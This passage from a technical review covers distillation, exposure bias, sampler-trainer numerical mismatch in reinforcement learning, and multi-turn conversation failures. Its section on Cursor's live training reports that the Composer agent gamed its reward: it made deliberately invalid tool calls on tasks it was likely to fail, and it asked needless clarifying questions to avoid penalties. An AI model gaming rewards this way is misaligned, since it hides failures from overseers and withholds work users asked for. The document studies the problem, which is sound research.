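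| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's text | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score to 60% by fine-tuning it on 400,000 teacher-written examples, then to 70% with on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would take about two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure assumes the teacher's text already exists, and both are extrapolated from a trend.

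The saving over reinforcement learning probably comes from the feedback, since the teacher scores every token while reinforcement learning typically gives one score to a whole answer. The saving is not evidence about exposure bias, because reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own text. The comparison with fine-tuning is closer to a test of exposure bias, but the two methods differ in the loss as well as in where the context comes from.

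*GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied on-policy distillation to planning sequences of tool calls. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student that could also see the correct tools and a breakdown of the task. On one of the paper's datasets, the student averaged 2.62 correct tools before its first error with on-policy distillation and 2.41 without it. Removing any of the other components tested made less difference. But the version without distillation also lost the teacher's extra information, so practice on the student's own plans may account for only part of the gain.

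By mid-2026, on-policy distillation was standard in post-training, according to *Pass the Baton* (2026). *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method succeeds only when the student and teacher have compatible patterns of reasoning and the teacher offers abilities that the student did not already encounter in training.

### Reversed exposure bias

One of Thinking Machines Lab's examples is a puzzle about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student model treated the puzzle as pure arithmetic. The teacher model, which could solve the puzzle on its own, penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding tokens.

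The teacher's scores are therefore only as good as its predictions in contexts that the student wrote. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the resulting problem reversed exposure bias. If d_T and d_S are the distributions of contexts that the teacher and the student produce, the two kinds of distillation minimize

off-policy: E over s ~ d_T of KL(π_T(· | s) ‖ π_S(· | s))

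on-policy: E over s ~ d_S of KL(π_S(· | s) ‖ π_T(· | s))

The first loss leads to ordinary exposure bias. With the second, the teacher has to guide the student in contexts the teacher would rarely produce. *ADWIN* (2026) measured this drift directly and found that as students' answers got longer, the teacher spread its probability over more tokens, and fewer answers had stayed entirely within the teacher's top choices. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the teacher's predictions became less confident and distinguished less sharply between good and bad tokens.

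Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, had teachers finish answers that students had begun.

| Share of the student's answer already written | Qwen3-4B teacher | DeepSeek 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% correct | 46.6% correct |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of unfamiliar text, because a half-finished wrong answer is hard to correct whoever wrote it, and the context is also longer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have the teachers continue their own half-finished answers, which is the comparison He and colleagues used to measure ordinary exposure bias.

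Their remedy provides better evidence. They used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct answers from students' unfinished attempts. On the same unfinished attempts, the Qwen3-4B teacher's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, even though it got 6.6 points worse at solving problems from scratch. Much of the original loss therefore came from a weakness that training could fix, rather than from attempts that were beyond rescue. Students of the adapted teachers scored 0.8 to 3.8 points higher on average than students of the original teachers. In two of the three pairings, the researchers also trained another copy of the teacher for the same amount on fresh problems, and its students did worse than the adapted teacher's.

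An unreliable teacher may make a student less accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a student on 904 problems that it usually or often failed. Accuracy fell in all eight distillation variants they counted, even as the student's KL divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. The student was getting closer to the teacher's predictions in contexts that already contained errors, which did not help it avoid those errors. But with the same software, a weaker student's accuracy on easier school mathematics rose from 43.6% to 48.2%.

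The size of the harm is very uncertain. Most of the main tests used the same 30 AIME problems, and three repetitions of one variant gave changes of −6.7, −20 and 0 points. The untrained student's score ranged from 40% to 46.7%. Yang and colleagues rely instead on the consistent direction of the results (sign test, p = 0.0078). That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because variants that share test problems are not independent. The successful comparison also changed both the student and the difficulty, so it cannot show which mattered.

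### Backtracking to the last good step

Wang and colleagues propose a method called MOTAB, which lets the student make mistakes but has the teacher answer only from a context that is still sound. It builds each training example as follows:

1. The student writes its reasoning one step at a time. For each step of n tokens, the teacher computes V = exp[(1/n) Σ log π_T(token)], the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the tokens.
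2. The software compares V with a threshold, γ = γ₀ · exp(−αH). H is the teacher's uncertainty at that point, so the threshold is lower where several continuations are reasonable.
3. If V falls below the threshold, the software looks back for the step where V dropped most sharply from a step that was still acceptable.
4. The teacher writes a new continuation from just before that drop.
5. The training text consists of everything the student wrote, a linking word such as "However", and the teacher's continuation.

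Suppose four steps have V values of 0.62, 0.58, 0.33 and 0.21, and the threshold stays at 0.3. Only the fourth step is below the threshold, but the largest drop is at the third. The teacher therefore continues from the end of step 2, without seeing steps 3 and 4. The student trains on all four of its steps followed by the teacher's correction, so it can learn to notice that it has gone wrong and return to an earlier point.

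With a Qwen3-32B teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, MOTAB averaged 66.6% on mathematics tests. The best competing method, in which the teacher immediately replaces any step to which it assigns too low a probability, averaged 59.4%. With a different teacher, gpt-oss-120b, MOTAB led 77.6% to 75.1%. Removing the backtracking lowered the AIME 2024 score from 34.2% to 30.8%, and leaving the student's mistakes out of the training text lowered it to 32.1%.

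The case for reversed exposure bias looks weaker when MOTAB is compared with on-policy distillation itself, as Wang and colleagues did on smaller models. They used the version in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the student and teacher on several likely tokens at each position instead of only the one the student sampled. MOTAB scored 33.75% on AIME 2024 and this version 32.9%, a difference of two correct answers in 240 attempts. On a larger set of easier problems, MOTAB scored 0.2 points lower. Either reversed exposure bias did little harm in this setting or comparing several tokens had already dealt with most of it. MOTAB's clearer advantage is that it needs less memory and works with a teacher that has a different vocabulary.

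### DAgger for a search model

In distillation, the teacher takes the role of DAgger's expert, but it may be wrong. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the correct next step is always known. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters searches a collection of documents for the passages needed to answer a question, such as where the father of someone's grandmother was born. It finds one passage at a time and adds it to the context for the next search. Ordinary training uses only correct passages as context. But when the model was used, 70% of its contexts at the third step of the longest questions already contained a wrong passage.

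To separate the harm done by wrong passages from the difficulty of the questions, Qiu and colleagues deleted those passages from the contexts and ran the same search again. The success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, so the model's own mistakes had lowered it by about 11 percentage points.

They then applied a variant of DAgger. In each round, the current model runs a search for each training question, and the software records the contexts it reaches. The target for each context is the earliest correct passage still missing, which the software takes from the answer key. These contexts make up half of the training data, and correct contexts make up the other half. Unlike the original DAgger, this version replaces the model's contexts in every round.

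Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the mistakes had to be the model's own by artificially inserting as many wrong passages as the model typically retrieved. The table shows how often the first five results contained every passage needed.

| Second half of the training data | All passages found |
|---|---|
| Correct contexts | 44.6% |
| Artificially corrupted, made once | 47.9% |
| Artificially corrupted, remade every round | 47.1% |
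| The model's own contexts, from a single early run | 48.4% |
| The model's own contexts, redrawn every round from that run | 47.0% |
| The model's own contexts, from a new run every round | 50.5% |

Artificial errors gave about half of the benefit, and real errors from an early version of the model were hardly better. The rest of the gain appeared only when the contexts came from the current model. This fits the idea behind DAgger, because a model's typical mistakes change as it learns. It also suggests that MOTAB could be weaker because it prepares its training texts before fine-tuning begins. But each row reports a single training run tested on 1,000 questions, so differences of about a point mean little, and even the gain from switching to the current model's contexts is only 21 questions.

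The new training helped the search model most when its context contained wrong passages, as expected if exposure bias was contributing to its failures. With two or more wrong passages, its success rate rose from 14.5% after ordinary training to 29.2% after the new training. With only correct passages, it rose from 67% to 69%. Deleting the wrong passages improved the model's results by 11.3 points after ordinary training and 2.2 points after the new training. The new training took 60 minutes, compared with 37 for ordinary training.

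Training the model on its own mistakes nearly removed its sensitivity to them. That is half of the test that could separate exposure bias from in-context learning. The other half is checking whether ordinary in-context learning still works after the training, which makes little sense for a search model of this kind. The result may not carry over to models that write text, because a program can rarely look up the right next step for them.

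### Training on live use

A developer can also train on real sessions, with real users and their files. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has done this with two models. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post of September 2025, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

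0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor released updated versions to users every two hours or so, because the method needs data from the current version. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions probably hardly changed. The improvement was mainly that users saw fewer unwanted ones.

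A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee useful suggestions. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimized its Copilot assistant for acceptance, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how much of the suggested code users keep.

Cursor's Composer is an agent that edits code and runs commands. Cursor first trains it in simulated sessions with the same tools as the real product. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the simulation has to be very close to the real product because the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in the March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is the hardest part to simulate, so Cursor added training on live sessions. Cursor collects billions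 of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours.

In a comparison that assigned users at random, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the post does not compare them with the gains from an equal amount of extra training in simulation.

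The model also learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor initially discarded any session with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since it then received no negative reward. Genuine failures probably made real attempts at those tasks less likely, and there was no penalty to discourage invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

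In the other exploit, the agent asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so asking a question let it avoid a penalty. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

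A training-deployment gap cannot explain either behavior, because the users, tools and code were real and the data came from the current model or one very close to it. The flaw was in the reward, so both are cases of specification gaming. They also meet the working definition of misalignment, at least in a mild form, because the agent could make valid tool calls and learned not to. Live training may even increase this risk because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the model can exploit every part of the system that turns user behavior into a reward.

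They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is true of failures that users notice. But Composer's feedback typically arrives within an hour of an edit, and a user may not discover a security flaw in accepted code for months. Until then, the edit counts as a success because it is still in the code.

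## Numerical mismatch between sampling and training software

Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs is meant to be on-policy, but it is usually slightly off-policy because the software that generates rollouts and the software that computes updates assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with the same weights. This sampler-trainer mismatch can make training collapse, though researchers disagree about why and about the best remedy.

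### Why two programs disagree

Developers use separate programs for sampling and training because each is fast at a different job. The sampler, typically vLLM or SGLang, generates text one token at a time. The trainer, typically FSDP or Megatron, processes a finished text all at once and computes how to change the weights. Both perform the same calculation mathematically, but computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2, because the format cannot represent 2.5. Models normally use 16 bits, so each error is much smaller, but the errors pass through dozens of layers.

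The sampler and the trainer assign similar probabilities to most tokens but occasionally disagree sharply. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, in a sentence that begins "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The probabilities nearly matched for most of the words, but where the sampler had written "that", the trainer gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model for text, images and sound, describes a more extreme case, in which some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and near 0.01 in the trainer.

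### How small differences multiply

Let π be the policy as the trainer computes it, μ the same policy as the sampler computes it, and R the reward for an output y. The update should follow the policy gradient

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

But the outputs come from μ. To correct for this, the trainer can multiply each output's contribution by an importance ratio ρ:

∇J = E[ ρ(y) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from μ and ρ(y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

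If the sampler generates a text twice as often as the trainer would, ρ is 0.5 and the text counts half as much. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the ratio is too. With δ_t for the difference in log-probability at token t,

ρ(y) = exp(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)

The table shows the ratio for a difference of 0.001 per token.

| Tokens | All differences in one direction | Random directions (typical size) |
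|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 22,026 | 1.1 |

Real differences do not fully cancel, because the sampler tends to pick tokens it gives too much probability. On text from the sampler, the average δ is exactly minus the KL divergence between the two programs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used about 20 million tokens to estimate this divergence at 0.0015 per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for the smaller Qwen3-8B. At 0.0015 per token, the logarithm of the ratio for a 1,000-token text averages −1.5, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.22.

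The ratio compares the probabilities of one exact text, and a model can usually express the same answer in a huge number of ways, so a large ratio does not mean that the model behaves very differently. The ratio matters mainly because it affects training.

### Collapse with and without the mismatch

Training can collapse for reasons other than numerical mismatch, such as a badly chosen learning rate or a flawed reward. To isolate the mismatch's effect, the zero-mismatch study introduced VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact runs the trainer's model code and always adds numbers in the same order.

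The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics twice, once with vLLM as the sampler and once with VeXact. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME reward of 0.534. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was also far more stable with VeXact. Since only the sampler changed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

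A further test with the smaller model suggests how this happens. An update should make tokens from better-than-average answers more likely and tokens from worse answers less likely. In the first ten training steps, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction with the ordinary sampler, compared with none with VeXact. The optimizer was improving the policy as the trainer computed it, but some of those improvements did not carry over to the sampler.

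The common warning signs can be absent in the early stages. In one vLLM run, the reward was already falling during the first 700 steps, but the average KL divergence between the new and old policies, both computed by the trainer, stayed close to its value in the healthy run.

### Number format

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16, the 16-bit format that most developers use. BF16 uses 8 bits for the range of numbers it can represent and 7 for precision, while the older FP16 format uses 5 for range and 10 for precision. The next representable number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole outputs about 24 times smaller.

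The test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. Training used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. The table gives the highest training accuracy.

| Format and correction | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
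|---|---|---|
| BF16, none | 73% or 84%, depending on the software | Collapsed |
| BF16, capped ratio for each token | 82% or 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, discarding outputs with a high ratio | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16, importance ratio without a cap | 99% | Stable |

In another test, training in BF16 became stable when the sampler used 32-bit numbers, although this made sampling nearly three times slower. The result supports the diagnosis because the trainer's precision had not changed.

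Later studies found FP16 less effective. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) reports that changing the format did not prevent collapse in its experiments. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes three models trained on school mathematics and tested on five sets of problems. On Qwen1.5-MoE, average accuracy was 31.02% with FP16 and 30.99% with no correction. The gains on the other two models were about 0.2 to 0.3 points, within the variation between runs. Qi and colleagues saw clear gains on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a close relative of one of these models, so the type of model does not fully explain the disagreement. When training is short or easy, there may be less of a collapse for FP16 to prevent.

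### Expert routing

Yu and colleagues' three models and Qwen3-30B-A3B are all mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of such a model, a router scores many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the token goes through, which may change the layer's output a great deal.

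Ma and colleagues ran the same texts through SGLang and Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Their remedy records which experts the sampler chose and makes the trainer use the same ones. This halved the KL divergence between the two systems to 0.00075, close to that of Qwen3-8B, a model without experts. It also made tokens with large disagreements about ten times rarer and slowed training by 3.45%. The paper reports that this method prevented collapse, while ordinary GRPO on one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed at step 120.

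Yu and colleagues also found that routing is a major source of the most extreme differences, which helps explain why FP16 did little for their models. But routing cannot be the only cause, because the 1.5- and 1.7-billion-parameter models that collapsed in the other studies have no experts to route between.

### Learning rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch depends on how training proceeds. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch rose sharply at about step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. With a learning rate ten times lower, the mismatch stayed small, even though the software and number format were the same. They suspect that large updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have a greater effect.

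They also prove a bound on the error in the gradient:

‖actual gradient − correct gradient‖ ≤ C · T²

T is the length of the output, and C depends on the mismatch per token. The bound grows with T² for much the same reason as the imitation learning bound. In the experiments, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, which raises the bound by a factor of 9 to 16. The remedy treats this jump as a warning and, after a delay of about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump, halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This kept training stable on both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

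However, a lower learning rate makes most kinds of instability less likely, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. The VeXact runs remained stable without a lower rate once the mismatch was gone. The two findings are compatible if the mismatch starts the instability and large updates make it worse.

### Capping the importance ratio

The exact importance ratio ρ removes the error on average, but it makes the updates very noisy. The average of ρ over the sampler's outputs must be 1, so if most long outputs have a ratio of about 0.2, a few must have very high ratios, and those few can dominate an update. Developers often apply the ratio to each token separately and cap it at a value C, such as 2, replacing ρ with min(ρ, C). The cap reduces the noise but brings back some of the error.

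The evidence on caps is inconsistent. Qi and colleagues found that capping token ratios only delayed the collapse, while discarding whole outputs with high ratios prevented it. Zhang and colleagues found that capping token ratios was the only correction of this kind that prevented collapse. In *LongCat-Next*, both kinds of correction delayed the failure by only a few steps, so its developers instead removed tokens for which the two probabilities were far apart in absolute terms. This method removes a token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01 but keeps one with 0.004 and 0.0001, although the ratio is 40 in both cases. With VeXact as a reference, combining token ratio caps with discarding whole outputs came closest to training without a mismatch.

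Yu and colleagues suggest that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally. A modest numerical difference can push the ratio past the cap when the model is unsure, while even a large one barely moves the ratio when the model is confident. They propose a cap of 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token. This cap is 2.15 when p = 0.5 and 1.02 when p = 0.99.

| Average accuracy on five sets of problems | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
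|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

A poorly chosen cap can do more damage than the mismatch. With a fixed cap of 1.13, Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy fell to 8.9%, compared with 28.9% before any reinforcement learning.

### The feedback loop

Supervised fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model, so it is puzzling that reinforcement learning can fail over rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin explain this by splitting the expected update at each token into two parts:

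E[R · s] = E[R] · E[s] + Cov(R, s)

Here, s is the direction that makes the sampled token more likely, and all averages are over the sampler's choices. The covariance term is useful because it reflects which tokens led to higher rewards. The other term, called drift, pulls the trainer toward the sampler when the average reward is positive. Without a mismatch, E[s] is zero, so there is no drift.

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" and always gets a reward of 1, so it has nothing to learn. The trainer gives "yes" a probability of 50%, but a constant error in the sampler raises this to 52%. The rollouts contain slightly too many "yes" answers, so the update moves the trainer toward 52%. The sampler then receives the new weights, and the same error raises its probability toward 54%. In supervised fine-tuning on samples from a fixed model that outputs "yes" 52% of the time, the student would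 stop at 52%.

Subtracting the average reward for each question does not fully remove drift, because some partial answers are still more promising than others. Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, subtracts E[s] from s instead. They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with quantized samplers, which store numbers in fewer bits to save time and memory. The cache in the table holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

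| Sampler | No correction | Capped ratio | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58% | Similar | Similar |
| 8-bit with a 4-bit floating-point cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit with a 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The figures are training accuracies. Score centering uses no importance ratios, so its success is good evidence that drift caused these collapses. But the samplers in the lower rows were deliberately crude, and Marek and Ryabinin can only infer that a milder mismatch has the same effect more slowly. They use this idea to explain a conflict in earlier work. Zhaopeng Qiu and colleagues found 8-bit sampling stable with a simple correction, while Microsoft's AI team saw runs diverge even though it used 16-bit sampling and tried to minimize the mismatch.

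Outdated weights are another source of mismatch. To keep their hardware busy, developers often let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer updates the model, especially when some agent tasks take hours. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) shows that this mismatch needs a different remedy. In its experiments, 40 steps of ordinary on-policy training on an arithmetic puzzle raised Qwen3-0.6B's test accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

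| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The test had only 64 problems, so small differences mean little, but score centering worked much better for rounding errors than for old weights. Li and colleagues explain that the numerical difference stayed at about 0.02 per token, while the difference from old weights grew with every update. They recommend giving the sampler new weights once the importance ratios become too uneven.

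Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* that the numerical difference also grew over hundreds of updates to Qwen3-30B-A3B, even though both programs received the same weights at every step. Capping the ratio slowed the growth, which suggests that biased updates were driving it. Li and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show this, and they used a much smaller model without experts.

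### Misaligned behavior and quantization

These studies link the mismatch to collapsed training and lower scores, not to misaligned behavior. Dong and colleagues use the term "objective-level hacking" for an error in the training objective that gives some tokens the wrong weight. Although the term sounds like specification gaming, the model does not exploit a reward or deceive anyone. A collapse is also easy to notice because the reward falls during training, whereas the misalignment in the earlier argument appears mainly after deployment.

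The mismatch may also have a less visible effect. Developers optimize the trainer's version of a model but give users the sampler's version, which may perform worse. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. As evidence, they point out that the stable BF16 method reached only 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for FP16. But that method also learned more slowly, which could explain the difference. When they ran one finished model in three formats, it scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in 32-bit format, so the format itself made little difference.

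Quantization for deployment changes a model more than switching between these formats does. Li and colleagues' 8-bit sampler differed from the trainer by about 0.02 in log-probability per token, or roughly 2% of each token's probability. A change of that size would rarely matter when the model strongly prefers one continuation, but it could when the model is almost evenly split between refusing a request and complying, since the first few words may determine the rest of the answer. The quantization experiments described here measured rewards and accuracy on mathematical tasks, so they do not show whether quantization changes safety behavior. A developer could check by running the same safety tests on the original and quantized versions, with many samples per prompt so that rare responses show up.

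## Models trained on single turns and used in long conversations

Developers often reward a chat model for one reply at a time, but people use it in conversations where each reply affects what the user writes next. This gap might explain the common complaints that models lose track of the task in long chats and that their safeguards weaken. Researchers have measured the first problem much more carefully than the second.

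### Rewarding one reply or a whole conversation

In single-turn reinforcement learning, prompts x come from a fixed dataset D, and the software scores the model's one reply y:

J_single(π) = E[ R(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y from π(· | x)

In the multi-turn version, the history h_t contains everything up to the user's t-th message, and the rewards for all T replies count:

J_multi(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ], with each reply y_t drawn from π(· | h_t)

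The next history, h_t₊₁, consists of h_t, the reply y_t and the user's response. The model therefore trains on conversations it helped shape, and training can reward a reply for improving later replies.

Suppose a user asks when the last train to Newport leaves, and several towns have that name. The model gives the right time 40% of the time if it guesses the town, and 95% of the time in its second reply if it first asks which Newport the user means. Under a single-turn objective that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing scores 0.4 on average and asking scores 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right would score higher than asking.

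Suppose the reward counts a correct answer in either of two turns. Asking earns 0.95. Guessing earns 0.4 plus whatever the model gains by fixing a wrong guess. If it recovers from half of its wrong guesses, guessing earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so asking is better. If it recovers from 95% of them, guessing earns 0.97 and is slightly better. With this reward, whether the model should ask depends on how often it can recover from a wrong guess.

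A model trained on single turns can still learn to ask clarifying questions, because a human rater or a reward model can give a good question a high score. But that score depends on a prediction of how the conversation would have continued.

Developers can also put a multi-turn history into the prompt and reward only the next reply. The model then trains on long conversations, but its reward still doesn't depend on how a reply affects later turns.

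### Lost in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared single-turn and multi-turn performance on the same tasks. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into smaller pieces, called shards. One problem asks how long Jay will need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version begins by asking only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last message will probably say three hours, but the correct answer is five because eight snowballs melt every hour.

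GPT-4o-mini played the user. It could see the whole task and revealed at most one piece of it per message, choosing whichever piece best fitted the conversation. Nobody told the tested model that the information would arrive gradually. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found simulation errors in fewer than 5%.

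They tested 15 models on six tasks and ran each instruction ten times per condition, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. In a control condition, the model received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. The table shows the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Task | Original prompt | Bulleted list | Split over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
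| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of many documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Splitting the instruction lowered the score by an average of 39% across all models and tasks, compared with the original prompt. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others. Their replies were longer, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

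The number of turns mattered little. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the drop appeared as soon as the instruction was split into two messages, and splitting it into as many as eight made no major difference. If small errors simply compounded from turn to turn, eight messages should have been much worse than two.

Laban and colleagues divided the loss in performance into a loss of aptitude and a loss of reliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs on one instruction, and unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that models mostly keep the ability to do the task but become much less consistent.

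However, the two measures are not independent. Four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100. A model that solves an instruction in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If the model then solves that instruction in only six of ten runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. An ordinary fall in the success rate would therefore look like a large loss of reliability. The two measures do show that the models could still solve most tasks, since they succeeded in some runs.

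Lowering the temperature did not make GPT-4o reliable in split conversations. Its unreliability stayed at around 30 when its temperature was reduced from 1 to 0, even when the simulated user also had a temperature of 0. With the original prompt, the same reduction cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8.

The scoring favored the split conversations. A model could make an attempt in every turn and received the score of its best one, while a single prompt allowed only one attempt (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version). On the other hand, the simulated user never complained about a wrong assumption, as a real person might.

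When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. The retest dates from February 2026, so it does not cover the stronger models released later that year.

### Mismatched intent or misplaced trust in earlier replies

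Two papers from 2026 offer different explanations for the drop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that guessing early is a rational response to training for helpfulness, which often penalizes evasive replies. When a user's message is ambiguous, the model assumes what an average user would want. They express the probability of a reply R in a conversation C as a sum over the user's possible intentions I:

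P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The first factor is how well the model carries out a known request, and the second is how well it works out what the request is. Liu and colleagues argue that a larger model may be better at the first but cannot recover information the user left out.

Their remedy is a mediator, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from a few pairs, each made up of a failed conversation and a successful prompt. The table gives average accuracy on four of Laban and colleagues' tasks.

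| Model | Complete prompt | Split over turns | Split, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

GPT-5.2 lost a larger share of its accuracy than the much older GPT-4o-mini. Forgetting is probably not the main cause, because adding a memory system that retrieves earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 53.6% to 56.5%.

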